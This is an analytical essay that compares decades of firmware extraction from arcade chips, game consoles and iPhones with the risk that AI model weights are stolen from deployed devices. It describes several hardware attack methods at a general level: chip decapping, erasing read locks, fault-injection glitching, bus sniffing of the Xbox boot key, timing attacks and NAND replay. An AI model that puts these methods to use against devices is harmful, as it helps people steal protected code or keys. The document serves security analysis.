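# Firmware extraction from consoles and other consumer devices as a precedent for the theft of AI model weights from deployed hardware

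## Where a device keeps its code, and where it keeps a model

Firmware is the low-level code stored in a device to start it and run its hardware. Every game console, phone and network camera contains some. Manufacturers often want to keep it private because competitors could use it to clone the product and attackers could search it for flaws. For decades, hobbyists and security researchers have extracted it anyway, by reading memory chips in place, desoldering them or opening them. The result is called a dump, a complete copy of a memory's contents outside the device.

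Companies now put AI model weights, as well as firmware, on hardware they do not control. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and knows the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fit into) can run the model. Deployed weights are weights on hardware that someone other than the model's owner physically holds, such as a phone, a car or a server in a customer's building. They are stored in the same kinds of chips as firmware and take nearly the same path through the machine, so the history of firmware extraction may help explain the risk of weight theft.

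### From power-on to running code

Stored code has a physical form, which is easiest to see in old hardware. In *Looking inside a 1970s PROM chip that stores data in microscopic fuses*, Ken Shirriff photographed a memory chip that held 1,024 bits in tiny metal fuses. An intact fuse stood for a 1 and a blown fuse for a 0. The crack in a blown fuse, about 700 nanometres wide, was just visible under his microscope. Chips of this type often held a computer's boot code. To see the fuses, Shirriff had to decap the chip, which means removing its package to expose the silicon. Modern memories are far denser and store bits as electric charge, but a laboratory with an electron microscope can make that charge visible, according to *Introduction to security for STM32 MCUs* (2026), STMicroelectronics' guide to its own microcontrollers (small single-chip computers for appliances, sensors and similar devices).

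A current phone also starts from permanent code. When someone switches on an iPhone, its processor immediately runs the boot ROM, which is built into the chip and can't be changed. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes the rest as a chain. The boot ROM contains one of Apple's public keys and uses it to check that Apple signed the next program, the bootloader, before letting it load. The bootloader then checks and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a check fails early in the chain, the phone stops there and its owner has to restore it from a computer.

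Whether an outsider can read a boot ROM depends on the product. On the STM32 chips, the factory bootloader is readable because it contains no sensitive algorithm, but some neighbouring parts of the same memory can be executed but not read.

Most firmware is stored in flash memory, which is rewritable and keeps its contents without power. STMicroelectronics describes flash inside the processor chip as easy to protect against outside attack, because the manufacturer can close the debug port (a test connection for engineers that otherwise gives access to the whole chip) and restrict the other interfaces. When the flash is a separate chip on the circuit board, anyone with the device can try to desolder it and read it outside the device, which is called chip-off reading. The company's guide therefore lists only cryptography as protection for external memory.

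Code and data move from flash into working memory as the processor needs them. Firmware that was unreadable in storage can become readable there. According to the guide, secrets may be encrypted in permanent memory, but in working memory they have to be "in plain view to be used". A microcontroller's working memory is on the same piece of silicon as the processor. Phones and servers need much more working memory, and most of it is in separate chips, so the data also pass over wiring outside the processor.

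Code is finally decrypted and run in the processor. Security designers commonly treat this chip as the boundary of what they trust, and *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, explains why. The features an attacker must reach on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip. Attacking a board takes a soldering iron and a debugging tool, whereas attacking a chip takes specialised laboratory machines and the patience to make sense of perhaps a billion transistors. STMicroelectronics puts the equipment for attacks from outside the chip at thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, and for attacks on the silicon at more than $100,000 and often millions. Harrison and colleagues say that a well-designed board converts board attacks into chip attacks. An attacker can still extract the secret, but at greater expense.

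### Locks, encryption and signatures

Manufacturers protect this path in a few basic ways that are easy to confuse, and much of the history of console hacking makes sense only if the reader distinguishes them.

A read lock is a chip setting that blocks requests to read out a memory. STMicroelectronics' *Proprietary code read-out protection on STM32L4, STM32L4+, STM32G4 and STM32WB Series MCUs* (2021) gives the commercial reason for it: software suppliers sell complex code to run on other firms' chips and do not want those firms, or their customers, to copy it. The lock does not encrypt the data behind it, so code stored unencrypted stays secret only if the chip blocks every read request. Fault injection, or glitching, attacks this check by disturbing the chip's power, clock or surroundings to cause an error the attacker can exploit, such as a skipped instruction.

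Espressif's *Flash Encryption*, the documentation for a widely used family of wireless chips, explains that when the feature is on, physically reading a separate flash chip does not recover most of its contents. The processor decrypts code as it loads, using a key stored inside the processor chip where software cannot read it. This makes the secret much smaller, because an attacker who copies the megabytes of encrypted firmware from the flash needs only the 256-bit key to decrypt them.

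Devices usually have several such keys, and the most important is the root key, from which the others are derived or on which they depend. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes one, a random number unique to each chip, which is fixed at manufacture and which neither Apple nor its suppliers can see. The keys for a phone's files depend on it, so the files can't be read if someone moves the storage to another phone. A second key is common to every device with the same type of processor. Someone who extracts a shared key can decrypt material from the whole product line, so Espressif advises against reusing a flash key across devices. Separate keys give less protection to content that is identical on every device, as firmware usually is and as a model shipped to a million phones would be, because an attacker only has to open one device to get it.

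Signature checks protect integrity, meaning that the code is what the maker issued. The manufacturer signs a program with a private key that never leaves the company, and the device verifies the signature with a public key that anyone may know. If someone alters a single bit of the program, verification fails, but a signed file is as easy to read as an unsigned one. Apple describes its boot chain as a guard against tampering, and Espressif treats signed booting and flash encryption as separate features. Signatures do help secrecy indirectly. A device that runs only the maker's code will not run an attacker's program for copying out its memory, so people who want a dump often begin by looking for a way around the signature check.

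### The same path with a model on it

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, focused on protecting weights because they capture the results of everything that went into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids training the model, but needs its architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND then put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A 2025 California law, reproduced in the National Law Review, defines a model weight as any number in a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs. This is narrower than the technical meaning because it covers only frontier models, which the statute, as printed by Counsel Stack, defines as those whose training took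 more than 10^26 operations.

Most models on phones and cameras are far smaller than that. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 studies of these models' security. They explain that developers move models off central servers so that answers come faster, less data crosses the network, and health or financial records can stay where the law requires. The developer trains the model elsewhere, compresses it and ships it for inference, which means running the finished model on new inputs. Theft is a recognised risk of this arrangement. About a quarter of the attack papers in the review concern intellectual property, as do about half of the defence papers.

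The model is stored on the device as a file in flash, often without protection. *Amulet* (2025), a proposal for shielding models on local devices, notes that developers often store models there unencrypted. Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* describes encryption as an option that developers can turn on when they build an app. Apple engineers Katti and Durant (2020) explained in their talk *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* that the file always stays encrypted in storage and the decrypted model exists only in memory. When the app first loads the model, the operating system fetches the key from Apple's servers and stores it securely on the phone, after which the app needs no network connection. This design is sensible for an app that has to work offline, but it means that after the first use the customer's phone holds both the encrypted file and its key, so the model's secrecy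 depends on how well the phone guards the key and the memory.

Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model* describes a scheme in which the developer encrypts the model together with a policy that lists which apps may use it. The encrypted file is safe to publish. On the phone, a system service checks the calling app against the policy and gets the decryption key from a small trusted program. The service then decrypts the model and passes it to the accelerator, a processor such as a graphics chip that specialises in the arithmetic of neural networks. When the app has finished, the service clears its memory, although Samsung warns that model data can remain inside an accelerator for some time.

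Like firmware, weights have to be in usable form somewhere while a device computes with them. Oesch, Weber and colleagues point out in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, that a device may encrypt a network in storage and authenticate it at boot, and still expose its parameters while it runs. The design in *Tessera* (2026) reduces this exposure by decrypting weights only as they enter the accelerator's on-chip memory. This keeps unencrypted weights out of main memory, but they are still unencrypted inside the chip. The known exception is homomorphic encryption, a family of techniques for computing on data without decrypting them. In a comparison in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the Confidential Computing Consortium rated it low on both speed and the amount of data it can handle, the two things a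 large model needs most.

### Enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part or mode of a chip, meant to keep the code and data in use there secret from the rest of the device and to prevent outsiders from altering either. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes enclaves, counts the operating system, the administrators and anyone with physical access to the hardware among the possible outsiders. Its definition covers customers' own servers and edge devices as well as the cloud. However, its stated aim is only to make attacks uneconomic, and it leaves long, invasive work on the chip itself out of scope.

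An enclave that keeps its data in separate memory chips also needs memory encryption, which encrypts data as it leaves the processor for those chips. According to Apple, its own enclave generates a new random key at start-up and encrypts each block of data it writes to memory, adding a tag computed from the contents. When the enclave reads the block back, the hardware recomputes the tag and halts the enclave if the two don't match. Newer chips also detect when someone has replaced a current block with an old one. Someone observing the memory sees only ciphertext, but how well this protects against a person with access to the wiring is disputed.

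These protections help a model's owner only if the owner can tell a real enclave from an imitation, which is what attestation is meant to establish. An attestation is a signed statement from hardware about what it is and what software it runs, with a signature that traces back to the manufacturer. The owner sends the weights in encrypted form, the device attests to its state, and the owner releases the decryption key only if that state is an approved one. Oesch and colleagues regard this gatekeeping as the enclave's most useful role on edge devices. Attestation cannot establish whether the approved hardware will then resist someone with physical access to it.

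Enclaves on small devices also tend to have too little protected memory for a whole model, so many designs load it in portions or shield only some of its layers. *Amulet* points out that shielding only some layers leaves the rest unprotected. Other designs send the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary accelerator outside the enclave. Oesch and colleagues note that in one well-known scheme of this kind, the enclave can verify that the accelerator computed correctly, but the accelerator still has access to the weights.

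### Copying a model and imitating it

People use "model theft" to mean several different things. Oesch and colleagues distinguish between copying a locked model, recovering usable weights, and repeatedly querying the device. An attacker who copies a locked model has a file he cannot run, much like a dump of encrypted flash, while one who recovers usable weights has the model itself. An attacker who queries the device can train another model to reproduce its answers, a technique known as distillation, but the imitation will have different weights. Samsung makes a similar distinction for its own product. Its encryption protects a model from direct inspection by other apps, but an app with permission to use the model can still probe it through its answers.

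Distillation is a serious commercial problem, but it falls outside the comparison with firmware. It requires only a model's answers, so it works about as well on a model in a data centre as on one in a phone, and securing the chip will not prevent it. The comparison concerns the second attacker, who wants the weights themselves and has physical access to the device.

Several decades of experience with consoles and phones bears on whether a model's owner can keep weights secret on hardware that an adversary holds. One view is that whoever holds the device will eventually extract its secrets, in line with STMicroelectronics' rule that "a successful attack is always possible". Another is that good hardware resists attack for long enough. The Xbox One's designers reasoned this way and, in the account that Harrison and colleagues cite, judged that tampering with the chip would cost more than several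 video games. Supporters of confidential computing hold that enclaves with attestation make it acceptable to run valuable weights on customers' machines. Others would keep the most valuable weights at guarded sites or inside tamper-responding enclosures, which detect intrusion and then erase the secrets or disable the device.

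## The case that possession wins: cartridges, desoldered memory and opened arcade chips

A long run of arcade games supports the view that whoever holds a device will eventually extract its secrets. Most of the evidence comes from MAME, a free program that has emulated old arcade machines since 1997. MAME runs the machines' original code, so its volunteers need a dump of every chip that contains any. They have copied both memories that manufacturers left open and ones they locked, and they often publish what went wrong as well as what they read.

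### Memory without a lock

A plain memory chip outputs whatever data it holds at the address on its pins. The chip has to work this way for the processor to read it, but an ordinary chip reader can supply the addresses just as well, so anyone with the chip and a reader can copy it.

The Future Is Now's *How I Dumped an Arcade Game for MAME* shows how little work extraction can take. A collector bought a cartridge of The Gladiator, a Taiwanese fighting game, and found that it was version 1.04, which MAME lacked. Only two chips differed between versions, and both were in sockets, so the collector could remove them without soldering. The collector already owned a chip reader, bought for modifying games. The only setback was a switch in the wrong position, which caused a half-hour delay. One dump matched a chip that MAME already had. The other contained encrypted code, but MAME could already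 run other versions of the game, so the copy worked without a new attack on the encryption.

Soldered chips take more skill to remove, but an attacker can read them in the same way afterwards.

Most arcade games were similarly exposed. *Technological Protection Measures and Digital Preservation* (Erickson and Rodriguez Perez, 2024) examines 3,783 arcade machines that MAME supports. According to TorrentFreak's *MAME Devs Spent 628 Years Cracking Protection on 712 Retro Games*, the study found that volunteers had to get around some form of protection on 712 of them, about a fifth. The article also gives a broader count of 1,072 games with some protection against copying, which leaves about seven in ten with none.

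Protection delayed a machine's preservation by an average of 10.6 months. Across 712 machines, that adds up to the 628 years in the headline. The total is misleading because it counts delays, many of which ran in parallel, rather than time anyone spent cracking. The average may also hide some very long delays, making the protection look weaker than it was, because MAME can support a game while one of its chips remains unread. Fire Shark, a shooting game by the Japanese company Toaplan, ran in MAME for years without sound because nobody could read the chip that controlled it.

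### Getting past a read lock

Many of the harder cases were microcontrollers, which store the program on the same silicon as the processor. They have no exposed wires between the two to tap, so an attacker has to get past the read lock. But the lock has to let the processor read its own program, or the chip would not work.

A hobbyist used this to read the NMK004, a sound processor in many games by the Japanese company NMK. The idea was already old. In March 2005 Nicola Salmoria, who had started MAME, was trying to give these games sound. He knew that the chip held the whole sound program in 8 or 16 kilobytes of internal memory, which nobody could read directly. He first wrote an imitation of the program by studying the unprotected music data next to it. This gave all the games sound, though in some it was poor.

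Later that month Salmoria published a way to get the original internal program, in mamelife's *How to dump a NMK004* (2005). The program looked up its music in an external memory chip. Someone could alter that memory to make the program treat its own code as music, then work out the code from what the NMK004 tried to play. Salmoria said the idea was theoretical until someone with the hardware skills tried it.

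Nobody did for nine years. In 2014 the hobbyist, known as trap15, got the chip to play its program through the sound output, recorded the result on a PC and wrote software to turn the recording back into code. The hardware news site Hackaday reported that he thought it ridiculous that no one had attempted this in twenty years. MAMEdev's *MAME 0.155*, the project's list of changes for that release, credits him with the program. He never opened the chip, and the lock worked as designed throughout. The twenty-year delay was therefore due more to how few people were willing to build the equipment than to the strength of the lock.

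When there is no such detour, an attacker can go after the lock itself, which is a setting stored on the chip. Many microcontrollers of the 1980s and early 1990s kept the program in EPROM, a type of memory that holds bits as electric charge and loses them under ultraviolet light. The lock was often a cell or two of the same kind. The sealed package keeps light off both, and exposing the whole chip after opening it would erase the program along with the lock. But the two are in different places on the silicon, so an attacker can open the chip, use a microscope to find roughly where each is, and erase the lock while keeping the program covered.

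CAPS0ff, a group of volunteers who open chips for the arcade community, did this to three Toaplan chips in December 2016. Each was a Hitachi microcontroller with 16 kilobytes of program memory. *HD647180 #19, #58, #102 the Terrific Toaplan Triplets* (2016) describes how the team guessed the position of the lock from a photograph of the silicon, which resembled other Hitachi chips they had already unlocked. They tested the guess on spare chips of the same model before opening the ones from the games Vimana, Teki Paki and Fire Shark. All three had damaged internal wires, probably from the factory, and the team had to repair two of them.

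The group reported its success on 21 December. A week later, MAMEdev's *MAME 0.181* (2016) announced real sound for the three games, along with programs from protected chips in several others, including Sega's Altered Beast and Golden Axe. Hackaday wrote that people had tried and failed to extract the Toaplan sounds for three decades. That overstates the time, since the games date from around 1990 and MAME did not exist until 1997. The article also included a fourth game, Ghox, whose chip is not in CAPS0ff's post.

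The same approach does not work on every chip. One of the posts leading up to CAPS0ff's *Operation Wolf c-chip c-omplete!* (2018) describes a later microcontroller, the PIC16F84, on which light erased the program but left the lock in place. The team read the chip by fault injection instead, shining light on one region of the silicon while the chip was running, which made it behave as if it were unlocked. In 2020 they tried this on more chips of the same model and failed, and they attributed the failure to their own test set-up.

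Fault injection can also make extraction repeatable. MAMEdev announced that someone had found a way to read the MC68705P5, another common protected microcontroller, by exploiting glitches, with a "reasonable success rate", and that a contributor had built a device to do it. The project could then run the original protection programs of a number of games that used the chip.

Attackers lost more hardware to some designs. The Spanish company Gaelco protected World Rally 2 and Touch & Go with a module that stops working when its small lithium cell dies. The scheme had seemed impenetrable to the MAME project, but Peter Wilhelmsen and Morten Shearman Kirkegaard extracted both programs in 2017, after much effort and, according to MAMEdev's *MAME 0.188* (2017), after "rendering several boards inoperable".

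### The Taito C-Chip

Taito's C-Chip, a protection part in Operation Wolf (1987) and several other games, is the best documented of the hard cases because CAPS0ff published detailed accounts of its own failures. The C-Chip looks like a single chip but contains a tiny circuit board with four pieces of silicon: a processor, working memory, an EPROM with the program for each game, and a custom chip.

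People had long been getting around the chip by imitating it. Bryan McPhail reproduced its behaviour for Taito's own 2005 re-release of Operation Wolf and later for MAME. He explains in his account, *Operation Wolf*, that he worked from a bootleg of the game. The bootleg had not reproduced everything correctly, so the official re-release was missing cutscenes and a boss. The imitation was good enough to sell, but it was not the original program, in the same way that distilling a model produces an imitation rather than the exact copy that stealing its weights would give.

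CAPS0ff's first serious attempt at the original used software. In an October 2017 report, archived with CAPS0ff's *Sega 315-5XXX ULAs* (2017), the group described photographing the permanent code in the C-Chip's processor and finding a factory test function in it. Given a 128-byte key, which was in the same code, the function would copy the protected program to memory that the rest of the game could read. The attack worked in MAME's simulation with a wide margin for error, but it failed on a real board. The team suspected that entering the test mode cut off communication with the outside, but they couldn't confirm it. They also cut the EPROM out of one module and rewired it by hand, which gave them half of the program.

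Those methods were meant to keep the module working. In March 2018 the team instead removed the custom chip, which destroyed the module but exposed the connections the chip had shared with the EPROM. The EPROM was a standard part that an ordinary EPROM reader could copy once the team had wired it up. CAPS0ff estimated that the work took roughly three hours per module. The first dumps came from Volfied, Superman and Bonze Adventure, with Rainbow Islands soon after. MAMEdev wrote that the dumps fixed some of the longest-standing problems in the emulator.

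In Harrison and colleagues' terms, this was closer to an attack on a circuit board than on a chip. The connections were about 0.15 millimetres wide, which is difficult to solder but far larger than the wiring inside a chip. Taito had put the memory and the component guarding it in one package, but the guard was a separate part that the attackers could remove.

Operation Wolf came last. Because its modules were fairly common, the team had used all of theirs for early experiments and had only a partial dump. A supporter donated another, but its contents matched Superman, and the team suspected that someone had swapped parts in a failed repair. The donor had one more, with its sticker intact, and on 30 August 2018 CAPS0ff announced a good dump. By then the team had wired up seven modules and obtained six dumps, not counting the modules lost in earlier experiments. The original program reached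 MAME some 13 years after McPhail had first simulated it, as he noted in *Taito Operation Wolf c-chip*, and 31 years after the game came out.

### Reading bits from photographs

A read lock doesn't protect the contents of a mask ROM once the chip is open. *A Mask ROM Bit Extraction Tool*, by Travis Goodspeed, a security researcher who writes software for reading these chips, explains why. Flash, EPROM and working memory hold their bits invisibly, as charge. In a mask ROM, the manufacturer writes the bits into one of the patterns used to make the chip, so each bit is a physical structure. This is expensive for each new program but very cheap for each chip, which suited mass-produced games. Because a lock only blocks electrical requests, an attacker can still read the bits by looking at them. On some chips the bits are visible as soon as the silicon is exposed, and on others the attacker first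 has to remove the layers above them or stain them.

Someone then has to turn the photograph into a file. Linux Journal's *Introducing the CAPS0ff Project* publicised an appeal for help with this. CAPS0ff had divided its pictures into small pieces and put them in a database, where volunteers could type the ones and zeros they saw in each piece. The project also asked for money to buy chips and chemicals. Software has since replaced some of the typing. Goodspeed traces the published tools back to 2013, and says that his own can put hundreds of thousands of bits in order almost instantly, although a person still has to mark out the rows and columns.

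Accuracy depends heavily on the size of the chip's features. In November 2017 CAPS0ff noticed that its transcriptions were getting worse for a family of graphics processors from Sega games. The later chips had slightly smaller features, which made some bits hard to tell apart. The team photographed those chips again at much higher magnification, partly to avoid mistaking specks of dust for bits. By May 2018 it had judged most of the Sega images acceptable, but its images of another group of chips were still too noisy to use.

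Even a perfect transcription may not be readable code. CAPS0ff's *If at first you don't succeed boil it in acid* (2020) describes three signal processors from Toaplan games such as Flying Shark and Twin Cobra. Nathan Gilbert, a volunteer, converted the photographs into bits but found that the bits were not in any simple order. He worked out the order after noticing that two of the chips held nearly the same program, except that one had extra code inserted in the middle, which let him see where the later bits had moved. The team never established whether the designers had scrambled the order deliberately or arranged the bits that way for efficiency.

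Each of these chips held 3 kilobytes, or about 24,600 bits. A fairly small language model with a billion weights, at four bits per weight, takes up four billion bits. Phones and servers also keep models in flash and working memory, which store bits as electric charge, so photographing the bits would take the laboratory equipment that STMicroelectronics describes. Optical reading carries over to weights less well than any other method in the arcade record.

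### Old chips, poor attackers and missing failures

How long a chip's contents stayed secret is a poor measure of its security, because for much of that time few people were trying to extract them. Nobody attempted the published attack on the NMK004 for nine years. CAPS0ff produced its first full dumps of the C-Chip a little over four months after its first detailed report of failure, although it had been working on the chip for some time before that report.

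The attackers also had very little money. Decapping groups often rely on donated boards, according to the Emulation General Wiki, and CAPS0ff raised funds through small online donations. In the same month as the Toaplan work, the team repaired a chip from the game Tatakae Big Fighter that had arrived with only 13 of its 40 pins attached. In an entry archived with CAPS0ff's *#4 is an NEC D8255A* (2016), they explain that they had no access to the right wire-bonding machine and considered time on a focused ion beam, which can cut and rebuild connections on silicon, too expensive. They replaced the missing connections by hand under a microscope. This part of the repair took about seven hours of lab work, and they then read the chip.

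Volunteers managed this with glue and patience, so supporters of the view that possession wins can fairly ask what a company or an intelligence service could do. But the volunteers were working on decades-old parts, and they had trouble with newer ones. In May 2018 CAPS0ff received eight chips that the senders believed were all of one familiar type. One of them, from the game BioFreaks, was a newer model. After opening a sample, the team found "much finer technology" than they had dealt with before and shelved it in favour of easier targets. They added that the chips they could dump trivially were running out. STMicroelectronics' high estimate of the cost of attacking silicon fits modern chips much better than the older ones the arcade community had successfully dumped.

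The attackers had two advantages that do not depend on the age of the chips. First, they could practice. CAPS0ff worked out its methods on spare parts before touching rare ones, and could risk ruining Operation Wolf modules because there were plenty of them. Anyone attacking a popular phone would have an even larger supply, whereas someone with a single leased server might get only one attempt. Second, an attacker needs only one good copy, so it doesn't matter that reading a C-Chip destroys it. Ape Cosplay (2025), an arcade forum member who designed an adapter to fit a more common version of the chip, says the 2016 Toaplan dumps also made it possible to replace the microcontrollers on some of the company's boards.

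The record is also a biased sample, in more than one direction. MAME's release notes list the chips that volunteers have read. The Glasgow study has the same limitation. According to CREATe's *Evidence on Technological Protection Measures*, the university's page on the project, the researchers searched MAME's own files for places where developers had encountered protection. If nobody broke a machine's protection and MAME therefore never supported it, that machine would not appear in the 10.6-month average. Leaving out such machines makes locks look weaker than they were.

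Unread chips can make locks look stronger than they are. CAPS0ff set the BioFreaks chip aside to do easier work. In 2020 it reported that someone had abandoned an attempt to read a Texas Instruments signal processor, partly because the images were too poor and partly because few people would have benefited. Neither case shows that a determined attacker would have failed.

The evidence is thinnest for the years when these secrets were worth the most money. The bootleggers who copied Operation Wolf had a commercial reason to read its C-Chip, but they settled for an imitation with mistakes in it. They may have tried to extract the program and failed, or the imitation may have been cheaper. A bootlegger who did read a protected chip in the 1980s had good reason to keep quiet about it, so the public record probably leaves out some early successes as well as many failures.

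## The same case after encryption: consoles and phones attacked through their keys

Copying an arcade chip was usually enough to get the program, because the chip stored it unencrypted. Desoldering and copying the memory of an encrypted device yields only ciphertext, and guessing the key is infeasible. Andrew Huang's memo on the original Xbox, *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (2002), cites a volunteer computing project that had been looking for a single 64-bit key for over four years and could by then test more than 100 billion keys a second. The Xbox used a 128-bit key, which has about 18 billion billion times as many possible values. Attackers therefore looked for a place where the device exposed the key, or got the device to use the key for them.

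### Chip-off reading and the iPhone 5c

When phones stored their data unencrypted, police laboratories could use chip-off reading to recover it from locked or broken phones. To protect people whose phones were lost or stolen, manufacturers then encrypted the storage and tied the key to the main processor.

*The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) describes how encryption works on the iPhone 5c, which Apple released in 2013. The phone computes a key from the owner's passcode and a secret number unique to its processor. That key unlocks a set of stored keys, which unlock the data. Someone who has only the memory chip lacks the secret number and can't test passcodes, because every guess has to go through the original processor.

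An attacker can still guess the passcode on the phone itself. A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possible values, so the phone limits attempts. After five wrong guesses it imposes waits that grow to an hour, and the owner can set it to erase everything after the tenth.

These limits became famous in February 2016, when the FBI could not unlock an iPhone 5c it had recovered from a terrorist suspect in San Bernardino, California. A court ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits, and Apple refused. The government dropped its demand in March, after announcing it had got into the phone without Apple's help. Several outside experts had suggested copying the memory chip and restoring the copy after every few guesses, but the FBI's director, James Comey, told reporters that this didn't work.

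Skorobogatov, a hardware security researcher at the University of Cambridge, showed that an attacker could get around the phone's limit on wrong passcode guesses. The phone stored its count of wrong guesses in a removable memory chip. He removed the chip, saved its contents, made six wrong guesses and then restored the saved contents, which reset the count to its earlier value. At first he had to restore the original chip each time, and trying every four-digit passcode would have taken about 40 hours. Once he could make working clones of the chip, the estimate fell to about 20 hours for a four-digit passcode; a six-digit passcode would take about three months. The parts cost less than $100.

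The work took much more skill than the price suggests. Apple's memory chips used an undocumented interface, and the phone wouldn't start from an exact copy of a chip's ordinary contents. He had to discover that the chip also contained hidden pages, which the phone accessed through unusual commands. He thought most of Apple's protections here depended on obscurity. Like CAPS0ff, he practised on spares, in his case broken phones he had bought on eBay.

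Skorobogatov's method removed only the limit on guessing the passcode. It didn't extract the number in the processor or break the encryption, so the safety of the owner's data still depended on the length of the passcode. He recommended eight characters, and wrote that attacking such a passcode would require direct access to the processor.

Chip-off reading thus no longer revealed a phone's contents, but it still let an attacker return the phone to an earlier state, because encryption keeps data secret without showing that they are current. To prevent replay, the phone has to keep its count of failed passcode attempts somewhere the attacker can't rewrite it. The iPhone 5c was a weak example even when Skorobogatov tested it, because the iPhone 5s, released at the same time, already had Apple's new Secure Enclave. He pointed out that models up to the iPhone 6 Plus used the same type of memory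 chip and suggested testing them, but did not test them himself.

The need for the original processor also made the attack riskier. CAPS0ff could destroy a C-Chip to read it, because the memory holding the program survived. An attacker can practice on spare units of an encrypted phone, but if he ruins the one processor that contains the number, he loses the data for good.

### The original Xbox: a secret between two chips

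A game console has no passcode and has to start by itself, so everything needed to decrypt its firmware must be somewhere in the box. Microsoft launched the Xbox on 15 November 2001 with a single security system. According to Michael Steil's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (2005), Microsoft wanted it to make running Linux, unlicensed software and copied games impossible. Steil belonged to a project that put Linux on the console.

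The system started from 512 bytes of secret boot code, which contained the 128-bit key and used it to decrypt the next program, stored in an ordinary flash chip. Microsoft had chosen a standard Intel processor with no room for secret code, so it put the boot code in the southbridge, a chip that connects the processor to slower parts such as the disk. Every time the console started, the boot code, including the key, crossed the circuit board unencrypted. Harrison and colleagues explain that a custom processor would have cost more, and that Microsoft assumed the connection was too fast for amateurs to read.

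Huang, better known as bunnie, was a graduate student at MIT. He began his running notes, *bunnie's adventures hacking the Xbox*, within a week of the launch. He first copied the contents of the flash chip. A compression program shrank the 1,024-kilobyte copy by only 20 kilobytes, which indicated that much of it was already compressed or encrypted. The copy included what looked like readable boot code with a decryption routine, but the routine produced only noise. When he overwrote that code, the console still started, so the real boot code had to be somewhere else.

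Huang thought the readable code was a deliberate decoy. Others later concluded that it was an old version of the boot code that Microsoft had left in by accident.

He considered opening the southbridge chip. He and his girlfriend had exposed the silicon of three Xbox chips, including the southbridge, in an evening at the laboratory, but metal wiring covered nearly everything of interest. A specialist firm would have charged about $10,000 to extract the contents. Most of the connections on the board were also hard to tap, because he would have had to attach a hundred or more wires at once. The connection from the southbridge needed only ten signals. Commercial equipment for reading it cost more than $25,000, so he designed his own circuit board, at around $50 a copy, and connected it to a programmable chip left over from his thesis. The design took three weeks of spare time, including five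 days waiting for the board.

Huang dated his memo 26 May 2002, and Reuters' *MIT Grad Student Hacks Into Xbox Security System* (2002) reported on 3 June that it had become public over the weekend. A laboratory would have charged thousands of dollars to read the secret inside the chip, but it could be obtained outside the chip for far less. The secret was the same in every Xbox, so nobody had to repeat the work. Huang concluded that a company that ships its secrets in its hardware should assume users will "eventually–and perhaps quickly–know your secrets."

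The key was enough to run other software because the boot code checked only for one fixed number near the end of what it had decrypted. Anyone with the key could write a new program, put the number in the right place and encrypt the result. Hackers soon took advantage of this by selling modchips, small circuits that people solder into a console to change what it will run.

Microsoft issued a second version with a new key and a seemingly stronger check, but both failed. The new key crossed the board by the same route as the old one. The new check computed a fingerprint of the program using a cipher called TEA, which produces the same fingerprint when certain bits are changed in pairs, so hackers changed a pair that sent the processor to their own code. Others feared prosecution under American copyright law if they used Microsoft's key, and they found several more bugs that made it unnecessary.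 One of these, which Huang added at the end of his memo, let an attacker skip the decryption by altering unencrypted start-up instructions in the flash.

Steil saw "good (and different) reasons for most of these mistakes" rather than treating them all as incompetence, according to a computer security lecture at the University of Texas at Austin that quotes him. One reason was cost, because nearly every compromise followed from the lack of space for boot code, and space on a chip costs money.

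Huang proposed fixing the console by having the boot code check a digital signature, so that the console would contain no key that could approve new software. An eavesdropper could still read the operating system as it crossed the board, but couldn't replace it. This would have met Microsoft's main need, which was to control what the console ran. Encrypting the connection would also have kept the data secret, but Huang estimated that it would raise the power needed to drive the connection more than tenfold. It would also add delay and make small transmission errors more damaging.

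### The Xbox 360: correct checks, wrong answers

The Xbox 360, released in November 2005, had a much better design, including keys unique to each console. Hackers first ran unapproved code on it by attacking its software. The console ran a hypervisor, a small program that supervises everything else and decides which code may run. Early in 2007, hackers published a flaw in the hypervisor that they could exploit by having the game King Kong load a malicious file. Microsoft had already released an update that fixed the flaw. To stop owners from going back to the vulnerable version, the console recorded its minimum software version in fuses, which the manufacturer or the console can blow but nobody can restore.

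Hackers got around the record by timing one of the console's checks. To check that nobody had altered the version information, the console computed a secret code from that information and compared it with the stored code byte by byte, stopping at the first difference. A guess with a correct first byte therefore took slightly longer to fail than one with a wrong first byte. A 16-byte code has 256<sup>16</sup> possible values, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which is too many to try, but someone who can confirm one byte at a time needs at most 4,096 guesses (16 × 256). Harrison and colleagues report that the attack could get past the fuse check within a day.

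In August 2011 hackers published a glitching attack that didn't need the old software. It briefly disturbed the processor while the console was comparing a program's fingerprint with the expected one, causing the processor to register a false match. The console then started the altered program. The attack could work even if the expected fingerprint and the comparison code were correct, because the error occurred in the chip as it ran the code.

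An attacker gained control of the main processor, and through it the console's secrets, because the 360 let that processor read important keys. The disc drive was a separate, earlier weakness. By spring 2006 hackers were circulating altered drive firmware that let the console play copied games. The drive held a key for proving to the console that a disc was genuine, and the first drives stored that key unencrypted in their own flash chip. Microsoft released a series of improved drives, and hackers broke those too. In one model, Microsoft had moved the connection that locked the memory to the inside of the chip's package, so hackers drilled into the package and cut the connection.

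Microsoft eventually stopped the glitching attack. Its first countermeasures removed signals that attackers used for timing, but the attackers found substitutes. Consoles with the last version of the circuit board repeated important checks, waited for random intervals between steps and filtered disturbances better in the processor. Harrison and colleagues write that this version is widely considered secure against physical attack. But by then Microsoft had been selling the console for years, and the hardware changes did not protect the units already sold.

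### A private key from Sony and a boot ROM from Nvidia

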